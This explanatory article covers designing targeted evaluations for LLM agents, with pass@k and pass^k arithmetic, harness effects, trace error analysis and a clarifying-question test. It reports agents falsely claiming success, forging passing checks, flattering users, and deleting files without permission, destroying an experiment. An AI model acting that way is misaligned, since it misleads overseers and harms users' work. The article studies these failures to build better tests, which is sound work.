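# Designing targeted evaluations for LLM agents and sourcing realistic task data

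## What an agent evaluation measures and what a single score hides

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does a job by taking actions. It searches files, calls other programs or changes database records, then reads the result and picks the next step. An agent evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives the agent an input and scores what it does according to a rule. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

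Most public benchmarks report an aggregate score, which is an average over many tasks that test different things. A targeted evaluation measures one behaviour, such as whether the agent asks a question when a request is too vague to act on. Teams that build agents use both, and results on one can improve while results on the other get worse.

### The parts of an evaluation

To test an agent that handles bookings for an airline, a developer writes a *task*, which consists of a customer's request to fly on Saturday, a starting state (a database of customers, flights and reservations) and a pass condition. One attempt by the agent is a *trial*. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Developers run several trials per task for this reason. The *trace*, or transcript, is the record of every message, tool call and result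 in a trial. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A *grader*, which may be code, a model or a person, decides whether the trial passes.

These definitions follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The guide also gives an example of why the outcome needs its own name. An agent's last message may read "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

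*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is built around that distinction. A second language model plays the customer (a *simulated user*), and the agent is given a written airline policy and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The conversation can take any course. When it ends, a program compares the final database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so failing either one fails the trial. The paper acknowledges that a pass is necessary for good service but may not be sufficient, because an agent that changes an order without the customer's confirmation breaks the policy and can still leave the database correct.

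Agents often report success on tasks they failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analyzed 9,876 traces from τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of failed airline trials and 47% of failed retail trials, the closing message claimed the agent had completed an action that never happened. A grader that relied on the closing message would have passed nearly half of those failures. Only 3% of failed telecom trials ended with a false claim, possibly because the simulated user can inspect the state, but one domain with 15 such cases is weak evidence. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, and a human check of 200 traces agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

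Checking the database can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic's guide describes a τ2-bench flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than the task's author had planned for, but the trial counted as a failure.

The *agent harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory and runs the model's actions. An *evaluation suite* is a collection of tasks that a team runs and reports together.

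### What a pass rate means

Whether a 60% pass rate is a problem depends on why the team keeps the tasks. A *capability evaluation* consists of tasks the agent often fails, which leaves room to measure improvement. A *regression evaluation* consists of tasks the agent already passes, so its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means that a change broke something. Rebooking a family of four onto two flights might start as a capability task, then move to the regression evaluation once the agent does it reliably. An average over both kinds of task is hard to interpret, because the same number can come from slow progress on hard tasks or from new failures on tasks the agent used to pass.

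Repeated trials raise a further choice. Suppose an agent passes a given task with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. Then the chance that at least one of $k$ trials passes, and the chance that all $k$ pass, are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three in a row and about a 98% chance of passing at least one of three. Over ten trials, the chances of passing all and at least one are roughly 6% and more than 99.9%. The chance of at least one pass in k trials, called pass@k, can be useful to a programmer who can generate several patches and keep one that works. An airline has more reason to use pass^k, the chance of passing all k trials, because each customer expects the booking to go through the first time.

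Nobody knows $p$ in practice. Yao, Shinn and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate both quantities from $n$ trials of which $c$ pass, and then average over tasks:

$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The first fraction is the share of possible draws of $k$ trials in which every trial passed. With 6 passes in 8 trials and $k=3$, it is 20/56, or 36%. Using 6/8 as $p$ in $p^3$ gives 42%. On average, this shortcut overstates consistency.

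These formulas average over tasks last, and the order matters. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each task has a pass^3 of 42%, while one that always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest has a pass^3 of 75%, even though both average 75% on single trials. GPT-4o's retail results in τ-bench fall between these extremes, with about 61% of single trials passed and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 2%. Much of the failure was therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which a developer can read, but the 61% average doesn't show this.

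### A total that rises while a behaviour collapses

Suppose the airline's developers have a suite of 200 tasks, 10 of which test whether the agent asks clarifying questions. In one, a customer with two Friday reservations asks the agent to cancel "my Friday flight", and the agent passes if it asks which one. A developer then rewrites the prompt to make the agent act faster and reruns the suite.

| Tasks | Passes before | Passes after |
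|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions (10) | 9 (90%) | 3 (30%) |
| All other tasks (190) | 131 (69%) | 139 (73%) |
| Whole suite (200) | 140 (70%) | 142 (71%) |

The total score rose by one point, even though the agent now cancels flights on a guess instead of asking the user. Each group of tasks changes the total by the change in its own pass rate multiplied by its share of the suite. The clarifying tasks are 5% of the suite, so a 60-point fall in their pass rate lowers the total by 3 points, while eight more passes on other tasks raise it by 4. Even if the agent stopped asking questions and went from passing all 10 clarifying tasks to passing none, that could lower the total by no more than 5 points.

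Random variation between runs can hide a loss of that size even without gains to offset it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 traces on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, and found that single-run scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores on a suite of 200 tasks would normally vary even more.

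The ten tasks on their own give a clearer signal than their number suggests. Suppose six of them flipped from pass to fail and none flipped back. If flips in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. Eight gains against six losses across the whole suite, by contrast, could easily happen by chance. But a team that tracks dozens of behaviours will see some sharp drops by luck, so it should run the ten tasks several more times before it blames the prompt.

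The numbers in the table are invented, but gains and losses do cancel in practice. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned from a set of medical questions and was then tested on four other tasks of 512 items each. On average, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, for a net change of 0.05 points. The experiment tested a language model on questions and involved no agent, and only grouping the lost items would show whether they share a behaviour. For agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier work in which configurations with similar overall means on a scoring rubric differed by 31 percentage points on clarity.

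Three companies described the targeted alternative in 2026. Anthropic's January guide describes how the team behind Claude Code, its coding agent, began with evaluations of narrow matters such as concision and file edits. LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents*, published in March, covers an open-source agent harness. LangChain labels each evaluation by the behaviour it tests, with clarifying questions under "conversation", and warns against blindly adding tests in the belief that more of them make a better agent. In September, *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), described developers who see a composite score move by a few points and cannot tell why. Their "behavioral evaluations" check single observable actions, and their first example is asking a clarifying question instead of guessing. All three are accounts of practice by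 companies that build agents, and none reports a controlled comparison between teams with and without targeted evaluations, so the case for these evaluations rests on the arithmetic above and on experience.

### Whose score it is

Splitting a total score by behaviour does not settle what the scores measure. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that a score depends on the model, the agent harness, the environment, the grader and the budget of time and computation. In their example, two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness under the same conditions, the gap supports a claim about the models, but only within that harness. If each model ran in an agent tuned by its own team, the gap is between two complete agents, and might come from better memory handling or more persistent retrying of failed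 calls.

So an evaluator has to declare a *candidate boundary* and a *condition policy* before comparing scores. The candidate boundary specifies whether the comparison is between models alone or whole agents. The condition policy specifies whether everything outside that boundary stays the same or varies on purpose to test robustness, meaning whether a result holds when conditions change. Zhu and colleagues treat two scores as directly comparable only when they share the target and the boundary rule and have compatible condition policies. If the airline swaps in a new model and edits the prompt in the same week, it can't attribute the difference in scores to either change alone.

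Evidence is mixed on how much the harness matters. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. No harness was best for every model. Each combination ran once per task, so noise accounts for some of the smaller gaps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) seems to show a smaller effect. Across three models and three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in results and the model 2.7%. The harness mostly affected cost, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

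The percentages are shares of different totals, so they are less contradictory than they look. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* measures shares of the variation in individual pass/fail results, most of which is unrelated to which agent ran. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) considers only differences in ability between agents. Among the SWE-bench Verified runs where models and harnesses overlap enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the harness 14% and the particular pairing 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. In all three data sets, the model accounts for roughly six to eleven times as much variance as the harness. Bulut's SWE-bench estimate rests on ten models and ten harnesses, and the interval for the harness share runs from 2% to 39%. The model usually matters most, but changing the harness can still shift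 a model's score by more than the few points that separate neighbours on a leaderboard. For this reason, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) rejects comparisons between models on long tasks unless the harness is public.

The environment and the budget can change a score even when the model and harness stay the same. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness and changed only the computing resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could kill a trial. With more than about three times the specified resources, agents could install large software packages and solve tasks that had been out of reach, so the tasks became easier. The engineers advise scepticism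 about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until the setups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set the resource limits in version 4.0.

The scoring rule matters at least as much. Harness-Bench gives partial credit for each finished piece of work in a task. About 51% of general-task trials reached 80% of the credit, and 26% earned all of it. The success rate for the same runs is therefore about one half or one quarter, depending on how much credit counts as success.

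### What aggregate benchmarks are good for

Aggregate scores do some jobs well, and the best evidence concerns ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_o^2$ is the variance from lasting differences between the things compared, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance from conditions that could change their ranking, such as the choice of tasks. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A buyer can therefore largely trust a benchmark's ranking when choosing a finished agent, but has much less reason to trust it when choosing a model for their own harness.

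More tasks of the same kind would barely help that second reader. When the uncertainty comes from having tried too few harnesses, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks helps more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

An aggregate score can also require few tasks. Bulut found that 25 well-chosen tasks recover an agent's standing on a full benchmark with a correlation of 0.98, so a short general test is a sensible first look at a new model. Mullen and Gunderman keep end-to-end benchmarks for a similar reason. These check whether the agent finishes whole jobs and show when something needs investigation, though finding the cause takes a lot of work. If the airline's total fell by fifteen points overnight, its developers would want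 to know before they looked at individual categories.

Hardy and colleagues qualify their figures by noting that a ranking that would hold up on new tasks like the benchmark's may not carry over to real work that the benchmark does not represent.

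## Choosing which behaviours to test

A team designing targeted evaluations first has to decide which behaviours to test. It can find candidates in traces of what its agent has already done or in a written specification of what the agent should do. Most practical guides start with the traces and call this step *error analysis*.

### Reading traces

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure that begins with collecting traces of real sessions, or of invented requests if the agent has no users yet. Someone who knows the users' work reads each trace and writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong. That person then groups similar notes into failure types and counts the traces in each. The team can then rank the types by how often they occur, how much harm they do and whether the team can fix them.

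Reviewers write the notes before setting any scoring criteria. In their longer guide, *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar warn that a reviewer with a checklist tends to overlook problems that aren't on it. A support agent might pass refund requests to a human, as company policy requires, and only someone who reads several of these conversations will notice how much the handoffs frustrate customers. Husain and Shankar also ask reviewers to record faults unrelated to the model, such as a missing tracking link, and to look for the causes later so they can review more traces.

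Readers note only the first fault in a trace because one mistake tends to cause others. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked mistakes in 2,518 traces from coding, computer-use and science agents. In the software tasks, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but model judges classified about two thirds of them as consequences of an earlier error. A team that counted every mistake would rank faulty actions first and might spend weeks working on them instead of the errors that caused them.

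This rule doesn't fit about 43% of the failed runs, where the failure built up gradually and had no single turning point. For these, the person reading the trace can note each independent fault instead, which takes longer.

Successful runs belong in the sample too. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, destroying the only copy of a long experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

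In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar advise that a person should annotate at least 30 traces before taking suggestions from a model, and that the team should review at least 100 in all. The team can stop when new traces no longer reveal a new failure type or change an existing one. The teams Husain and Shankar have seen typically repeat this review every two to four weeks.

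Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, starts smaller. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, he suggests reading one trace or a handful and asking which step the agent most often did worse than a person would have, though a mature system might eventually need thousands of examples. For an agent that writes research reports, the steps might be writing search queries, fetching results, choosing sources and drafting. If the queries make no sense, the team works on that step first. Ng, too, builds a prototype and reads its outputs before he defines any measure of error. In Part 1 of the same letter, his example is an agent that processes invoices. It could get the due date, the amount, the payer or the currency wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Grouping errors by step suits an agent with a fixed workflow. An agent that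 chooses its own steps has no stable list of steps to count errors against, so grouping by failure type works better.

None of these numbers comes from an experiment, but it is easy to work out what a sample of a given size will catch. A failure that occurs in a share $f$ of sessions appears at least once among $n$ random traces with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A failure that affects 5% of sessions has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in 30 traces and a 99% chance in 100. For a failure that affects 1% of sessions, the chances are 26% and 63%. Someone who has stopped finding new types of failure after reading 100 traces has probably seen the common ones, but can easily have missed several rare ones.

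The counts also depend on how the team picked the traces. Husain and Shankar recommend a deliberately diverse sample, and after the first 30 traces they let a model search for likely failures. This uncovers more types of failure, but the counts no longer estimate how often users encounter each type. *AI Evals* advises keeping some random traces in every batch, and a team that ranks failures by frequency should count only the failures in those random traces.

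### An example with 100 traces

Suppose a company's programmers use a coding agent for small repairs, and a reader goes through a random 100 of its sessions. Nothing went wrong in 42 of them. The other 58 fall into seven types, with invented counts and costs:

| First thing that went wrong | Sessions | Minutes lost each time | Total minutes lost | Possible first fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed at an unclear request | 17 | 20 | 340 | Tell the agent when to ask |
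| Reported success without running the tests | 14 | 30 | 420 | Require a test run in the prompt |
| Missed a relevant file | 11 | 15 | 165 | Improve the search tool |
| Changed code outside the request | 8 | 10 | 80 | Tell the agent to limit its edits |
| Forgot an earlier instruction | 5 | 15 | 75 | Repeat key instructions in long sessions |
| Lost access when a login expired | 2 | 10 | 20 | Renew the login automatically |
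| Deleted files without permission | 1 | 960 | 960 | Block deletion until the user approves |

Guessing happened most often and file deletion least often. But deletion wasted the most time, because restoring the files took two working days, and skipped tests wasted more time than guessing.

That new order depends on one deletion in 100 sessions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. At these costs, deletion stays at the top only if its true rate is above about 1 in 230. The team should therefore look for more cases, for instance by pulling every session in which the agent ran a delete command. Such a search gives only a minimum count. In the traces that Rahman and colleagues audited, a pattern search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, which a judge found only by reading the whole trace.

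Multiplying frequency by severity also works poorly when the harm can't be undone. A wiped production database is worse than a few thousand small delays, even if the total time lost is the same. A team can list such failures separately as things the agent must never do, whatever their rank. *AI Evals* suggests a similar separation in reporting, with one pass rate for checks that should block a release and another for problems the team can tolerate.

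The team can fix some failures without an evaluation, such as the expired login, which needs an engineer. If the prompt never told the agent to ask about unclear requests, the team should add that instruction before building an evaluation, since Husain and Shankar reserve automated evaluations for failures that persist after such fixes. The team should also consider how much work an evaluation takes. A few lines of code can check whether the trace contains a test run, but deciding whether a request was unclear enough for the agent to ask a question takes judgement. For a model judge, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per failure type.

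Mullen and Gunderman advise starting with a single recent mistake, such as an agent forgetting to run unit tests before marking a task as done. The programmers here could start with the same behaviour, turn several of the 14 traces into runnable tasks, and add the block on deletion while they look for more cases.

### Behaviours from a written specification

A specification states what the agent must and must not do. Much of it may already exist. The guide *Agent Evaluation* recommends drawing an agent's instructions from documents such as company policies, with explicit rules for edge cases and the exact actions the agent should take. Each rule can supply a behaviour to test. If an airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, a developer can test that rule before the agent has ever broken it. Mullen and Gunderman's two examples from coding agents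 are running the local validator after a change to a build file and searching the web for today's weather instead of answering from memory.

Reading traces alone would miss many such rules. If a failure occurs in one session in 500, a random sample of 100 traces has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. Reading more traces helps find rare failures, but not failures that have had no opportunity to occur. For example, a refund tool that launches next week has no traces, and perhaps nobody has yet tried to talk the airline's agent into revealing another passenger's booking. A model update can also introduce a new fault. ChatGPT became sycophantic after a GPT-4o update in 2025, although OpenAI had already warned against flattery in its written specification.

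Rahman and colleagues drafted a list of 88 failure types from an initial reading of failed traces and from earlier research, including some types that they expected but had not seen. Ten of the 88 never occurred among 6,967 mistakes. By reading the traces, they also found that agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, a hazard they had not anticipated.

Husain and Shankar are sceptical of evaluations for failures that nobody has observed. They argue that an LLM can fail in too many ways to predict, and that a team that writes evaluators before features will waste effort on imagined problems. They make an exception for precise constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor. Before a team writes an evaluation for a severe but hypothetical error, they want the team to provoke the error at least once by attacking its own agent.

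Requiring an observed failure before building an evaluation is sensible for ordinary faults but too strict for severe ones. Ten failed attempts to provoke a deletion are weak evidence of what will happen over 10,000 sessions. When a few lines of code can check a rule and breaking it would be disastrous, the evaluation is worth having even if the agent has always passed.

Traces can also reveal gaps in the specification. *AI Evals* notes that many teams discover from their traces that the agent ignores preferences they never wrote down, such as a wish for short answers. The remedy is to add the preference to the specification, then test it if the agent still gets it wrong.

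### Sorting the tests

LangChain draws on both sources for Deep Agents. Its developers use their own agents every day and turn errors into tests, and they also write tests by hand for behaviours they consider important. Others they adapt from public benchmarks. They sort the results into six categories:

| Category | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| File operations | Reading, writing, editing and searching files |
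| Retrieval | Finding information across files and combining it |
| Tool use | Choosing the right tool, chaining calls, keeping track of state |
| Memory | Recalling earlier context, picking up preferences, saving lasting facts |
| Conversation | Asking about vague requests, acting correctly over many turns |
| Summarization | Coping when a session outgrows the text the model can take in, and recovering details afterwards |

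The rule is to group tests by what they measure, not where they came from. LangChain takes tasks from several public benchmarks, including FRAMES, whose tasks measure retrieval, and BFCL, whose tasks measure tool use. If these were grouped as "external benchmarks" and the group's score fell, a developer wouldn't know whether to look at the search strategy or the tool descriptions.

Each test also has a docstring, a short note in the code that explains how the test measures a capability. The note helps developers decide later whether a failure matters and whether the test is still useful.

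A seventh label, "unit_tests", covers checks on the software, such as whether the harness passes the system prompt to the model. LangChain runs these checks but leaves them out of the scores, because any model passes them. Including them would shrink the differences between models' scores. For example, if one model passes 30 of 50 behavioural tests and another passes 40, they score 60% and 80%. If 50 software checks that both models pass were included, the scores would be 80% and 90%.

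Another team shouldn't copy the six categories unchanged, because they all describe capabilities and none covers actions an agent must not take. The unauthorized deletion would probably end up under file operations, where one failure among dozens of passes is easy to overlook.

### How much of the reading a model can do

A long trace can take a person an hour to read, so teams give part of the work to models. Once a person has annotated 30 to 50 traces, Husain and Shankar let a model group the notes and suggest failure types for new traces. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the list of failure types while a person annotates, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and picks which traces to read next. People still do the first reading and make the final decision on the groups, because a model might merge "app crashes after login" with "login takes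 too long" as login problems even though they need different fixes.

Research on *automated failure attribution* tests a harder skill. A model receives the trace of a failed run and must name the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, on which the best method found the right step in 14.2% of cases. By October 2026 the results were much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, on traces from the same dataset. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of the short traces, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. The scores on the longer traces all correspond to whole numbers out of 28, so there were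 probably only 28 of these traces, and the differences between the models mean little.

Agents now often run for far more than 29 steps, and accuracy on long traces is lower. None of the six judges that Rahman and colleagues tested, among them GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the first mistake in more than a third of coding or computer-use runs. The best judge on each kind of task came within three steps of it about half the time. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed traces averaging 156 steps. Their best method, run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found 24.1% of the root causes, though a stronger model might do better. Specialized search methods don't reliably make up for the lower accuracy on long traces. *FALAT* (2026) reports 29.1% for its own method on the longer Who&When traces, but the same method found only 2.8% of the root causes in LongRCA Bench.

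Models tend to miss early mistakes. One explanation, from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), is that later steps inherit the first error and can look worse than the step that caused it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in one of three systems, where accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last. In the same study, one method located 28% of the decisive steps when given full traces, but only 16% when given the agents' outputs without their inputs or the system's configuration. A team that plans to analyse traces should therefore log what the agent received as well as what it produced.

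People find the task hard too. In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Rahman and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often, so agreement depends on how a mistake is defined and on the type of trace. Some of the models' apparent errors are probably due to ambiguity about which step is correct.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the step labelled as an agent's first mistake is where its chance of success drops. They restarted the agent from points along 47 failed coding runs, 331 times per run on average, to see how its chance of success changed. Four OpenAI models then labelled the first mistake in each run. For 66% of the labels, the chance of success didn't drop at the labelled step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the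 step with the largest drop. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labels tested.

Error analysis is still useful for choosing what to test despite this result, because Shen and colleagues measure each step against the agent's usual behaviour. If an agent almost always makes a certain mistake at a certain point, its chance of success is already low one step earlier, so the mistake causes no drop. A team choosing evaluations wants to find such habits. A label that doesn't help the team decide where to restart a run can therefore still identify a behaviour worth testing.

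Choosing which behaviours to test depends more on the type of failure than on the exact step where it occurred, but models are also unreliable at identifying the type. Rahman and colleagues had two Gemini models sort the same mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.66 for ten broad families of failure and 0.30 for the detailed types. A table like the one for the coding agent needs the detailed types, so a person should check the model's labels before anyone uses them for ranking.

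Models also disagree about which runs failed. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. Newer models still have this problem. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in at least eight of ten successful runs, while the human annotator did so in at most one. Some of those runs may contain real mistakes that the agent recovered from. Flagging too many runs gives the team more to read, but a judge that flags too few can hide a whole failure type, which the team will then find only in the random traces that a person reads without the model's help.

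## Writing the task and its pass condition

Once a team has chosen a behaviour to test, it needs a situation where the behaviour can occur and a rule for deciding whether it did. In the invented sample of 100 coding sessions, the most common fault was guessing at unclear requests. The test therefore checks whether the agent asks a question when a request is *underspecified*, meaning that the request leaves out something the agent needs and can't look up.

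### A test for clarifying questions

Suppose a programmer in one of those sessions typed "Raise the timeout to 30 seconds." The project's settings file had two timeouts, one for payments and one for search, and the agent changed the wrong one. To turn this into a task, the team builds a small project with the same ambiguity. Both timeouts start at 10 seconds, and nothing in the code, comments or change history shows which one the programmer means. The team decides in advance that the answer is payments, and the agent can learn this only by asking.

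The agent passes if it asks which timeout to change, does so before editing either one, and then changes the right one. A developer could write this test, and a companion test with a clear request, as follows:

```python
BEFORE = {"PAYMENT_TIMEOUT": 10, "SEARCH_TIMEOUT": 10}
AFTER  = {"PAYMENT_TIMEOUT": 30, "SEARCH_TIMEOUT": 10}
ANSWER = "The payment one."

def user(question):
    if asks_which_timeout(question):       # model judge: yes or no
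        return ANSWER
    return "I don't have an answer to that."

def test_asks_when_unclear():
    run = run_agent(BEFORE, "Raise the timeout to 30 seconds.", user)
    useful = [q for q in run.questions if q.answer == ANSWER]
    assert useful                                 # asked the right thing
    assert useful[0].settings_then == BEFORE      # before any edit
    assert run.final_settings == AFTER            # and used the answer

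def test_acts_when_clear():
    run = run_agent(BEFORE, "Raise the payment timeout to 30 seconds.", user)
    assert not run.questions
    assert run.final_settings == AFTER
```

Here `run_agent` starts the agent in a fresh copy of the project, sends the agent's questions to `user`, and records the settings whenever it asks one. The `user` function reveals which timeout to change only if the agent asks about that. If it revealed the timeout in reply to any question, an agent that asked "Should I run the tests afterwards?" would learn the answer without having noticed the problem.

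The agent should pass only if it asks for clarification. Checking only the final settings would not work, because an agent that guesses will pick the payment timeout about half the time. Checking only that the settings are unchanged would also pass an agent that refuses, defers or produces empty output. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of vague requests to agents that manage servers and software releases, treats these three and clarification as separate kinds of inaction.

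`run.questions` has to include questions in ordinary messages as well as calls to a dedicated tool, or the test will fail agents for asking in the wrong format. The test compares only two settings, not the whole file, so an agent that tidies a comment still passes. Changing code outside the request was a separate fault in the sample and should have its own evaluation.

The team also writes a *reference solution*, a known correct result that shows that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct answer. For the unclear request, this is a scripted run that reads the settings file, asks "Do you mean the payment timeout or the search timeout?", receives the answer and changes the payment timeout to 30. The clear request needs a separate script without the question.

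Anthropic also suggests checking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run. Here they might disagree, since one programmer may want the agent to ask a question, and another may prefer that it change one timeout and mention the other in its summary. The team has to settle this before writing the test, for instance by requiring a question whenever a wrong guess could affect live payments.

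Anthropic also advises that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. A deliberately underspecified request breaks this rule. The test is fair only because the agent can get the missing fact by asking, so its instructions should state that someone is available to answer.

### HiL-Bench

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI, tests the same behaviour on a much larger scale. Specialists removed or obscured information in each of 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database questions from the BIRD benchmark. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 of these gaps, called *blockers*, with three to five per task. Of the blockers, 42% are missing values, as in a question about "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions.

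HiL-Bench's reviewers rejected any blocker that failed one of seven criteria. A blocker has to be realistic, prevent a correct solution, have a single exact answer, and fit the existing task. Its answer must not appear anywhere in the agent's environment, must not follow from the answer to another blocker, and must be practically impossible to guess. The timeout task would fail the last criterion because it has only two possible answers. HiL-Bench can grade just the final code or query, because the answers are so hard to guess that a pass implies the agent asked. An agent could pass the timeout task by guessing, so its test has to check directly whether the agent asked.

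Two automated checks test whether a task is hard because of its blockers. Reference models may pass at most 5% of the time when they have no way to ask questions, and at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

Most blockers become visible only once the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions from the description alone. A set of requests that are obviously vague on first reading, like the one about the timeout, therefore tests only the easier part of the behaviour.

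The agent asks through a tool called `ask_human()`. A model judge compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and one question can resolve only one blocker. The authors then compute

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{blockers resolved}}{\text{all blockers}},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

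Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas a plain average of the two would be 44%.

In the first experiments, the share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three runs (pass@3) fell steeply when they had to find the gaps themselves:

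| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were relevant, but it asked only roughly one per task and resolved 14% of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task and resolved 59% of the blockers, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Pass rates understate how many blockers an agent resolves, because it has to resolve all of them to pass a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four blockers will find all four only 13% of the time.

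These results are already old. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard now has Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33. The leaderboard doesn't label this score, but it is probably pass@3, because the weakest models' scores are close to their pass@3 across both kinds of task in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper, so the setup has probably changed. The best leaderboard score is about twice that of Opus 4.6 and falls within the 77% to 87% that the four models in the table averaged with full information, so the best agents have closed most of the original gap. Pass@3 is a generous measure of this behaviour, though, because an agent that guesses in two attempts out of three can still pass, and a programmer would not call that agent reliable.

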